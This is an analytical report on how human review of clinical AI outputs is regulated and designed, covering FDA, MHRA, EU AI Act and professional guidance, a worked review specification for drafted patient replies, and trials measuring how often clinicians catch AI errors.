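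However, a right to talk to a person does not guarantee that the person makes the decision. A nurse can sit with a patient while software reads the scan. The right can also leave patients worse off. Someone who faces a four-month wait for a specialist may prefer an AI's answer today, and Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher rate than for any AI system they tested.

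The best reply is that talking with patients and making decisions about their care are hard to separate completely. A patient who asks "why?" needs somebody who understands the decision and could change it, and a nurse who can only read out the result is not much help. This justifies having a knowledgeable person within reach of every patient, but it doesn't require that person to have checked the AI's output beforehand.

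The World Medical Association wants patients to be able to refuse AI and request a human-only assessment "where feasible". Where AI is too deeply built into the system for that, it asks for safeguards that keep the patient's data anonymous, which protect privacy but do not provide the human assessment the patient requested.

### The principle as a value and a design aim

Most official texts state the principle as a value without spelling out what it requires in practice. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health lists human autonomy first among its six principles and says this means people should stay in control of medical decisions. Its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can handle images as well as text, keeps the same six principles and warns that health workers may overlook errors or improperly hand difficult choices to a model.

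The World Medical Association's statement is more demanding. Its "physician-in-the-loop" rule requires a licensed physician, not just any user, to review every AI output before it affects care and to keep final authority. But the statement's opening paragraph accepts that AI may work independently in "specific, well-defined tasks" under human accountability. If the rule covers all outputs, AI could not do those tasks independently. Doctors' associations that adopt the statement could cite it for or against autonomous screening.

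China's official position resembles the stricter version of the principle. People's Daily Online's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026) covers guidelines that the science ministry announced in August, from the medical ethics subcommittee of the national science and technology ethics committee. Under the guidelines, AI outputs may not serve as final diagnoses, doctors keep the final decision, and humans remain ultimately accountable. The guidelines are for medical imaging research, including clinical application of the technology, so they don't determine whether the same rules apply to AI used for prescribing or as a scribe.

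In the United Kingdom, the people who gave evidence to the National Commission could all agree that AI should support clinicians, but they had different concerns. Young people, carers and people with learning disabilities wanted to be able to speak to a person and to opt out. Healthcare professionals worried about their own judgement and the gradual loss of skills. Companies worried about who would take the blame. A rule that addressed one group's concerns might therefore do nothing about another's.

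Regulators have also turned the principle into an aim for designers. In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA jointly published ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices, which HealthExec's *10 principles that 3 regulators deem essential for healthcare AI development* reprints. Under the seventh, developers should judge how well the human-AI team performs, not only the model by itself. This principle applies only where the model has a human in the loop, and doesn't require one. It is the easiest to test of all the official versions of the principle that AI should support clinicians. A developer who followed it in the kidney trial would have reported 57.5%, not 77.1%.

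### The principle as a test of what counts as a device

In the United States, the principle helps determine which software the FDA regulates. Under federal law, decision-support software that meets four criteria is not a medical device, and its developer can sell it without FDA review. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines. It must support health professionals, not patients. The developer must also intend it to let professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

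The FDA has changed how it interprets these criteria. A former commissioner, writing for the US think tank AEI, recalls that the agency's 2017 to 2019 policies exempted tools that explained their recommendations, and that it tightened the criteria in September 2022 because of concerns about automation bias and urgent decisions. The 2022 guidance drew criticism, according to *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. The FDA published looser guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January.

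The main change is that the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. With this kind of software, the doctor only has to approve a recommendation rather than choose from a list.

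The FDA recommends that developers meet the independent-review test by stating the intended use, identifying the input data, and describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing data. Software for urgent decisions fails the test because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can fall outside device regulation, but the same tool is regulated as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

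None of this requires the developer to show that clinicians read the information available to them, or that they catch errors when they do. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test usability. Suppose two hospitals buy the antibiotic tool, and doctors at one study the basis for each recommendation while doctors at the other accept it in three seconds. The tool has the same legal status at both hospitals. It is regulated less because clinicians are expected to review its recommendations, but nobody has to check whether that review works.

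The same FDA document defines automation bias and explains that it gets worse under time pressure, which is why the agency still regulates tools for urgent decisions. But a doctor in a busy clinic can be just as rushed when writing a routine prescription. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, expects that wider use of decision support could increase both automation bias and the loss of clinical skills. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), another law firm's summary, links the changes to the agency's wish to get AI products to market faster.

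There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Congress created it, so the FDA can interpret the criteria but can't abolish them. Many of the exempt functions are simple, such as allergy warnings and reminders about overdue tests, and reviewing every one would be slow and expensive. The disclosure the FDA recommends would also give doctors more information than many get now. These arguments are strongest for simple software and much weaker for a language model that recommends treatment, because the doctor can check the cited guideline but can't easily see what the model left out. In Wu and colleagues' tests, omissions made up more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors.

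The exemption also fits badly with the regulators' principle about the human-AI team. They wrote that principle for medical devices, so it doesn't cover decision support that is exempt from device status because of human review. The developers whose products depend most on the human reviewer are therefore under the least pressure to measure how the reviewer and the software perform together.

### British rules for ambient scribes

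The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, defines software as a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. An AI scribe that only transcribes or summarises a consultation is not a device because its purpose is administrative. Software that drafts a discharge letter, or suggests billing and diagnosis codes from terms the clinician used, is not a device either. A clinician reviews the output in all five of the MHRA's examples of products that are not devices.

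Clinician review alone doesn't exempt a product from being regulated as a medical device, though. In Britain, a scribe that also suggests diagnoses is a device even if a clinician checks every suggestion. In the United States, software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory results can avoid device status if the doctor can review its reasoning. The British rule depends less on the promise that doctors will do so.

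Whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device depends heavily on what its manufacturer says about it. The MHRA gives the example of two scribes with identical functions, one of which is a device only because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A manufacturer can avoid this classification by making no medical claims, but not by adding a disclaimer while making such claims elsewhere.

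By contrast, the MHRA treats an agent as a device when it saves its notes without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them. None of its examples covers a scribe that saves notes without review but orders nothing. Such a scribe might still be unregulated if judged by purpose alone, although its errors would go straight into the record.

In *Ambient voice technology regulation*, the trade association techUK welcomed the clarity of the MHRA's decision. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports doctors' dismay that the MHRA was relying on them to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision not to regulate all automated voice*, the Royal College of Physicians objects more broadly. It argues that scribes select what is important enough to include in a summary, which makes them "inference machines" that can influence later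 care. The College also fears that responsibility for errors will fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals.

The college is right about summaries, although its argument is weaker for plain transcripts. A clinician who reads a fluent summary an hour after the consultation can easily miss that it leaves out a symptom the patient mentioned once. NHS guidance previously required suppliers on its approved list to register their scribes as Class I devices, the lowest risk class. Losing that requirement may matter less in practice than it sounds, because registration put a scribe under device law without anyone outside the company having tested it. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the commission's finding that manufacturers place many AI products in Class I by their own declaration, which tells regulators little about the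 risks.

### Laws that reserve decisions to clinicians

Some legislatures have banned certain automated decisions. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision. The ban does not cover approvals, so insurers may still automate them. This makes sense as protection for patients, since a wrongful denial can leave someone untreated, while a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money.

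An Illinois law passed in August 2025 comes closer to a right to human contact. It bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own, but licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score draws strongly on it. The ruling makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off each result. The same argument could be made against a hospital whose staff nearly always follow a score. The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

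### Devices that diagnose without a clinician

Regulators have already authorised AI that the strict version of the principle forbids. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Staff at a primary care clinic take the photographs, and no clinician has to interpret them. The patient is referred to an eye specialist or advised to come back for screening in 12 months.

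Before the authorisation, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared its results with those of a specialist reading centre. The system detected about 87% of the people who had more than mild disease and gave the correct result to about 90% of those who did not.

An eye specialist examines patients with a positive result before any treatment, so a clinician still makes the final decision for them. Nobody checks the negative results, which are the majority because most people tested have healthy eyes. About one in eight of the people in the trial who had the disease would have gone home with a false negative result.

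Adding a reviewer would not necessarily help. Family doctors do not normally grade retinal photographs, so having one confirm each result would mostly be a formality. An eye specialist could provide a real check, but screening in primary care is meant to reach people who don't get to a specialist, many of whom might otherwise have no eye examination that year. Patients keep most of the human contact, since they see the clinic's staff either way. Responsibility is harder to assign, because the doctor who ordered the test did not make the diagnosis, and the manufacturer has more control over the test's accuracy than anyone in the clinic.

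The system's maker had to run a trial and go through FDA review, while the maker of the antibiotic tool may need to do neither because a doctor can look at the tool's reasoning. That difference is defensible if doctors catch most of the tool's mistakes. If they don't, patients have better evidence about the autonomous system than about the antibiotic tool.

Autonomous clinical AI has so far been authorised only for narrow tasks. In Europe, Oxipit obtained certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays without a radiologist only when it finds no abnormality and leaves the rest to people. The World Medical Association's concession about well-defined tasks would cover both products, but its physician-in-the-loop rule would exclude them. China's rule against using AI output as a final diagnosis would probably exclude them too, because the software's answer is final for patients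 with a negative result.

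## How the review of a single output is designed

The World Medical Association's rule that a physician must review every output leaves most of the design to the hospital. A hospital could comply by giving a doctor the full record, enough time and an easy way to report mistakes, or by providing a long list of drafts and a button that signs them all. A review step is easier to judge if the hospital writes a specification for it, which needs eight parts.

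### The eight parts

The design of a review starts with what triggers the output. A doctor who asks the software for a suggestion already has a question in mind and may notice if the answer doesn't fit. A sepsis score runs automatically, and its alert may reach a nurse who is busy with another patient. Automatic triggers find patients nobody was worried about, but they create far more outputs to review.

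The specification should also name the role that receives the output and the training that role needs. Clinical skill alone isn't enough, because software can make mistakes that a person wouldn't. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list several things that can mislead software for reading head scans, including calcium deposits, movement during the scan and changes left by earlier surgery. A radiologist who knows about these can check the affected scans more closely.

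Another design choice is whether clinicians record their own view before they see the output. Once a radiologist has seen a box around one part of a scan, it is hard to examine the rest without being influenced by it. Recording a view first keeps that view independent of the output and leaves evidence of whether the output changed the clinician's mind. It also takes longer, and people may cling to an answer they have already given. That may be why participants in the kidney trial, who answered alone first, so often didn't adopt GPT-5's corrections. The trial can't confirm this because no group saw GPT-5's answer first.

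A reviewer can check only what is on the screen, so the specification has to list the evidence, uncertainty and known limits that appear with each output. If a whole letter has a single confidence figure, the doctor can't tell which sentence is doubtful. Clinicians may also trust a wrong prediction if its explanation looks satisfactory, as Evans, Bryant and colleagues (2026) warn in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*. Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, wants generative tools to have traceable sources. These seem more useful, because a doctor can open the blood test behind a sentence and check the number.

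The hospital has to define what each review action (accept, edit, reject or escalate) does in the patient's record. If an edit overwrites the draft, nobody can later tell whether the software or the doctor introduced a mistake. If a rejected draft disappears, the hospital can't count rejections. Escalation might hold the output until a senior doctor decides, or only send that doctor a copy without delaying the output.

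Logging the reason for each override lets the hospital distinguish a clinician who disliked the wording from one who spotted a wrong dose. But if rejecting takes three clicks and a typed explanation while accepting takes one click, the design encourages clinicians to accept. Letting them pick from a short list of reasons would reduce this problem, as would occasionally asking for a reason when they accept.

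The last two parts are how long the reviewer has and what happens if nobody responds. If a clinic allows 30 seconds for a note that takes two minutes to read, the reviewer won't have time to read most of it. The clinic also has to decide whether an output that gets no response should wait, go ahead without review or pass to somebody else. Waiting is fairly safe for a routine letter but dangerous for a suspected stroke.

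### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers some of these parts. It requires developers of high-risk systems to build in oversight measures, or to identify measures for the deployer to carry out, in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

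- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

The list in Article 14 covers the limits that reviewers need to understand and their power to reject an output. It doesn't cover who triggers the tool, whether the clinician commits to a view before seeing the output, how long review should take, or what happens when nobody responds.

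The EU AI Act doesn't require a human in the loop. A system could comply if a person can override or stop it, even if nobody approves each output beforehand. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the Act has no similar rule for diagnoses.

The clause on automation bias requires only awareness. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard this duty is to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on developers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. That criticism seems right, because a doctor who has read the developer's warning in the manual may still accept a wrong answer at the end of a long shift.

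Article 14 won't apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. The original date was 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act published in July 2026, delayed it by a year. Hospitals may still come across older dates. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for healthcare facilities published in June 2026, gives August 2026 as the deadline for high-risk systems.

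Most AI medical devices will count as high-risk. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that a device is high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it usually does for diagnostic and decision-support software. Devices that manufacturers may certify themselves, such as some in Class I, can fall outside this category.

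Even after August 2028, Article 14 may not apply to every high-risk device. Devices already on the market will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission can also limit parts of the AI Act, including Article 14, where device law protects patients equally well or better. The deadline for those decisions is 2 August 2027, according to *AI Act Documents*, an online copy of the amended text. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical devices and limit how far the AI Act applies to them.

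Technical standards are also late. Manufacturers that follow the EU's official standards are legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have so far published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A manufacturer preparing for 2028 therefore has no official standard for human oversight and can't be sure how much of Article 14 will apply to its device.

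### FUTURE-AI and CHAI's assurance guide

Voluntary guidelines can be more detailed than a law that covers every industry. In the FUTURE-AI guideline, Lekadir and colleagues place human oversight under usability, one of six principles. They ask developers to let users check the AI's inputs and results, flag errors or implausible explanations, and overrule predictions. Under traceability, another of the principles, they ask for a log of the AI's predictions, the clinicians' decisions and any problems. A hospital could use this log to count how often clinicians overrule the AI.

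The experts rated every recommendation twice, once for research prototypes and once for tools intended for clinical use, because tools that affect patients should meet a higher standard. But the recommendations are general, so a developer who accepts that users must be able to overrule the AI still has to work out what the screen looks like and how long the user has to respond.

The *Responsible AI Guide* (2024) from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) describes keeping a human involved in decisions as "generally preferable" in high-stakes fields such as healthcare, and as a requirement for many applications. This leaves room for some tools to make decisions without human involvement.

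The guide's main contribution to workflow design is its order of work. It covers six stages, from defining the problem to deploying and monitoring the tool, and applies the same five principles at each. It also treats poor fit with clinical workflow as a separate risk, alongside bias and drift. A hospital following it would ask who will review the output while still deciding what problem to solve, rather than adding an approval button at the end. However, the 2024 text was a draft for public comment, and its editors said future versions would identify more clearly who is responsible for each action, which anyone writing a review specification needs to know.

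Guidance on clinicians' role is often limited. Evans and colleagues compared 32 frameworks for developing or evaluating decision support and found that nine made no recommendations about healthcare practitioners. Only seven addressed how people and AI interact, and the frameworks lacked detail on difficult topics such as how to communicate risk.

### How an override reaches a committee

A radiologist who overrides the software protects one patient. Protecting the next patient requires somebody else to learn about the error. Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and other fields, describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. They then monitor again to see what changed. The same loop runs at the level of single cases and across the organisation, as in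 the framework's example of software that looks for bleeding on head scans:

| Step | For one scan | Across many scans |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The radiologist notices a missed bleed or a false alarm | The clinical safety officer follows trends on a dashboard |
| Assess risk | The radiologist judges that the error could harm the patient | The safety officer reviews the pattern and its effect on care |
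| Decide | The radiologist overrides the output | The radiology governance committee limits the software to certain patient groups |
| Intervene | The radiologist corrects the report | The clinical lead suspends the software for the affected uses and reports the problem to the vendor |

Suppose the software misses small bleeds in patients who have had brain surgery. Each radiologist may see one such case a month and correct it without much thought. The safety officer can see the pattern only if the corrections are in a log, and only the committee and the clinical lead can stop the software from being used on those patients.

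The example is weakest on that log. Radiologists document "clinically significant" discrepancies where local rules require it, and are otherwise free to ignore the software. The safety team looks for clusters of overrides in its weekly or monthly review, but it won't find one if each radiologist considers the missed bleed too minor to report. Software that automatically records every output and the clinician's response would solve this. Gaube and colleagues list such audit logs as useful tools, but their framework treats oversight technology as optional. Making the log compulsory would be safer.

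The researchers tried out their template by filling it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. Filling in the template is a good way to find gaps in a plan, but it can't show whether patients will be safer.

### A system built around physician review

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a system built by Google researchers in which patients get no advice until a physician approves it. Its chatbot, g-AMIE, is adapted from AMIE, which interviews patients and works out possible diagnoses. g-AMIE may ask questions but may not give the patient a personal diagnosis or recommend a treatment, test or referral. A separate AI agent checks each message for such advice before the patient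 sees it, and can revise it up to three times.

After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note and drafts a message giving the patient a diagnosis and next steps. A physician opens both in a "clinician cockpit", which the team designed with ten outpatient doctors. It shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

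The physician can do this review hours after the interview, which is the main difference from live supervision. In live supervision at the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes. Supervision was even closer in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), where physicians continuously monitored the conversations as AMIE gave possible diagnoses directly to real patients of a Boston clinic. Continuous monitoring is probably safer for the patient in the chat, but it occupies a doctor for the whole conversation.

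Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases, with actors playing the patients by text. The actors repeated each case with two groups of clinicians who had to follow the same no-advice rule. One group was 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and draft messages without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had done the interview. Independent physicians rated the results, and an automated grader checked the diagnoses.

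| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to the no-advice rule | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20% | 16.7% |

The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 6.7% of cases and made them worse in 21.7%. Editing helped more often when a person had done the interview and the diagnosis was more likely to be wrong. As drafts get better, reviewers may therefore have less to add and be more likely to make a good draft worse. The independent physicians rated the reviewer's decision favourably in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and mostly faulted the editing in the rest.

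The edits still had some value. Reviewers consistently corrected facts that g-AMIE had made up, and they often added important tests or a higher level of care. Some of g-AMIE's errors could have mattered. In one case, it missed pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The ratings may also understate the value of the edits, because reviewers made some edits for purposes such as billing, which the independent physicians may not have considered.

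Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, though comparing across studies gives only a rough estimate. Reviewers also found the work tiring, partly because g-AMIE wrote much longer notes than the clinicians did. The clinicians were also at a disadvantage, because physicians rarely interview a patient without sharing their opinion, and nobody had trained them to do it.

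The cockpit's main strength as a review step is that the physician can compare every claim in the note with what the patient wrote. It does less to protect the physician's own judgement, because the proposed diagnosis is on the same screen as the transcript and a physician can read it before forming a view. Several reviewers also found the choice between approving the message and asking for a follow-up too narrow, and said they wanted better ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly.

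### A specification for drafted replies to patient messages

Drafted replies are a good test of the eight parts because they are common and can look harmless. Suppose a primary care clinic buys software that drafts replies to patient portal messages. In the EU, Article 14 would bind the developer only if the software counted as high-risk. That is more likely if it drafts advice about medicines than if it only arranges appointments. Either way, the clinic can use Article 14 as a checklist.

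The table gives one reasonable set of choices. "No" in the last column means neither Article 14 nor Gaube and colleagues' head-scan example contains a rule the clinic could copy. The times are illustrative, and a real clinic would set its own by timing its staff.

| Part | The clinic's choice | Does the guidance settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Each new message triggers a draft, except that messages mentioning emergency symptoms go straight to a nurse | No |
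| Recipient and training | Nurses review routine drafts, and prescribers review drafts about medicines or new symptoms. Both first practise on drafts with planted errors | Partly. The AI Act asks for competence, training and authority, but names no role or course |
| Committing to a view | The reviewer reads the message and picks "reassure", "book a visit", "change treatment" or "act today" before the draft appears | No |
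| Evidence, uncertainty and limits | Each fact links to a dated entry in the record. The software highlights facts without a source and lists the records it could not search | Partly. Article 14 covers limits and interpretation, and Ko asks for traceable sources, but the way to show uncertainty is open |
| Actions in the record | Accept sends the reply under the reviewer's name. Edit saves both versions. Reject keeps the draft in the audit log only. Escalate holds the reply and passes the message to a named doctor | Partly. Article 14 requires the power to disregard or reverse an output, but does not say what the record should keep |
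| Reason for an override | The reviewer taps "wrong fact", "unsafe advice", "missed urgency", "other clinical reason" or "wording" | Partly. Gaube and colleagues want reasons on record, but their example covers only significant discrepancies |
| Expected time | Two minutes for a routine draft and five for a clinical one, which the clinic counts as working time | No |
| No response | The reply never sends itself. The message passes to a covering clinician after four working hours, and to the on-call doctor at closing time | No |

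Suppose a patient writes that they have felt dizzy since starting a new blood pressure tablet. The message concerns a medicine, so it goes to a doctor who can prescribe. The doctor reads it and picks "change treatment" before seeing the draft reply, which tells the patient to drink more water and stand up slowly. Because the doctor has already chosen something else, the draft's reassuring tone stands out.

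The draft also mentions a daily dose of 5 mg. The doctor follows the link and finds that the software used an old entry from before a colleague doubled the dose last week. The doctor rejects the draft, taps "wrong fact" and phones the patient. If the safety officer finds the same reason on several other drafts about medicines, the clinic can switch off drafting for messages about medicines until the developer fixes the problem.

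If the doctor had gone home early, the message would have moved to a colleague, and the patient would have received an automatic receipt with no advice from the software, saying only when to expect an answer and whom to call if they felt worse. This protection requires the clinic to pay for somebody to be on cover. A system that sent the draft after four hours would be cheaper, but it would have told this patient to drink more water while they were taking twice the dose the software assumed.

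Asking the doctor to commit first is the most debatable choice in the table. It adds a few seconds to every message, and staff may start clicking the same button each time. The clinic could require it only for messages about symptoms and medicines, where a wrong first impression can do the most harm. It could also compare the choices with the final replies to see whether staff are taking the step seriously.

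The clinic should also measure how long staff take to write careful replies without the software. If properly checking a draft takes just as long for a certain kind of message, the clinic has little reason to keep using drafts for it. Cutting the review time would make the software look more efficient, but only because staff were checking less.

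## Whether reviewers catch AI errors

The doctor who checked the dizzy patient's dose caught the mistake. A clinic that sends thousands of AI-drafted replies needs to know how often its doctors would catch such mistakes, and how often they would introduce errors into correct replies.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs and 300 of them (3%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches and fixes 60% of the errors leaves 120. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 1% of the 9,700 correct outputs, that adds 97 errors, so the total falls from 300 to 217.

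This is a smaller gain than "catches 60% of errors" suggests, because review has cut the total by only 28%. There are about 32 correct outputs for every wrong one, so the reviewer's catch rate has to be more than 32 times the rate of wrong changes before review does any good. Small differences in either rate matter a lot:

| Errors before review | Share caught | Correct outputs wrongly changed | Errors after review |
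|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60% | 1% | 217 |
| 300 | 60% | 2% | 314 |
| 300 | One third | 1% | 297 |
| 100 | 60% | 1% | 139 |

In the last row, the clinic has bought a more accurate tool and kept the same reviewer, but it ends up with more errors than it would without any review.

Counting every error equally ignores how serious each one is, though. A reviewer who stops ten overdoses but makes twenty letters slightly worse has helped patients overall, even though there are more errors. Physician review of g-AMIE's drafts was somewhat similar, since the edits made the diagnosis worse more often than better but also removed facts the system had made up.

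### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers measure the catch rate by giving clinicians AI outputs with errors that the researchers have already located. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues that resembles the clinic's task. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington each handled 18 patient messages that came with an AI draft. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors removed them before "sending" the replies.

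On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each faulty draft, and only one fixed all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. If a clinic's reviewers did as badly, and wrongly changed 1% of the good drafts, their results would match the third row of the table, where review removes three errors out of 300. The estimate is rough because the study covered only 20 doctors and four errors. Doctors in a simulation also know that no patient will come to harm.

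Doctors who have studied AI can also be misled. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

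The doctors with sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the faulty set scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with the faulty set.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three where both groups saw sound advice, so the gap on the faulty cases was probably wider. But the trial had no group working without AI, and some of the gap must come from doctors with faulty recommendations missing the help that the others received, rather than from following bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, reports that in a simulation with 223 health professionals, which did have a baseline, incorrect AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it.

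Radiologists showed the same weakness before language models were common. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists thought an AI system was suggesting the grades, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

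| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. People may be just as vulnerable to bad advice from a colleague. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

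AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham that tested readers on a commercial AI tool's actual mistakes. Ten readers looked at 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with the tool's marks on the images. In 14 cases, the tool had missed a cancer. Readers typically found 71% of those cancers on their own, but only 39% with the tool. In another 14 cases, the tool had marked something harmless, and readers correctly cleared 21% of these without the tool and 39% with it.

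The readers were fairly good at dismissing a false mark but much worse at noticing that a mark was missing. Eye tracking showed that they also looked slightly less at the missed cancers, with 0.44 fixations per second against 0.47 unaided. That difference is tiny, so they may have seen some of these cancers and dismissed them because they were unmarked.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a similar result for a person who reads after the AI. As first reader, the AI found 83.6% of cancers and radiologists found 84.3%. The second reader's final decisions caught 90.7% of cancers after a radiologist's reading but only 85.2% after the AI's, a gain of 6.4 percentage points over the radiologist and 1.6 over the AI. The study had few enough cancers that chance could explain part of this difference.

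The most recent planted-error trial used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with the model's recommendations, three of which again contained serious errors. This time, all the physicians could see the faulty advice. Half also saw a note on ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. The trial can't show which cue was responsible.

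### Older models, current models and rare errors

Planted-error trials measure what people do when a model is wrong, not how often it is wrong, which the researchers decide. A result like the 2023 mammography one may therefore last longer than results about a particular model's accuracy. Doctors had similar trouble with an invented AI in 2023 and with ChatGPT-4o in 2025. The ChatGPT-5.1 trial shows that a warning still helps with text from a newer model, but every physician in it could see faulty advice, so we can't tell from it whether newer models mislead people more or less than older ones.

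The kind of error the reviewer has to find does change with the model. A mistake that researchers write into a recommendation could be easier or harder to spot than the omissions that were common in the NOHARM tests. The kidney trial, which used GPT-5's own mistakes, is more reassuring than the planted-error trials, because bad advice led participants to change only one correct answer to a wrong one. But most of its participants were specialists, and all had answered before they saw the advice.

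Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they should be in a clinic. The researchers made half of the recommendations wrong in the two ChatGPT trials, 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the 2023 mammography study, and 22% of the drafted messages. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) used 12 wrong results among 90 chest X-rays, which is closer to ordinary clinical work, but a 13% error rate would still be alarming in a product on sale.

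Reviewers may be more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Someone who checks 200 drafts and finds nothing wrong may come to see checking as a waste of time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people lose the ability to engage with a system that seldom needs their input, although much of their evidence on AI agents comes from programmers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a higher share of cancers in a reading list may subconsciously change how readily a radiologist calls something abnormal. If so, a reviewer who expects almost no errors may need stronger evidence before calling something an error.

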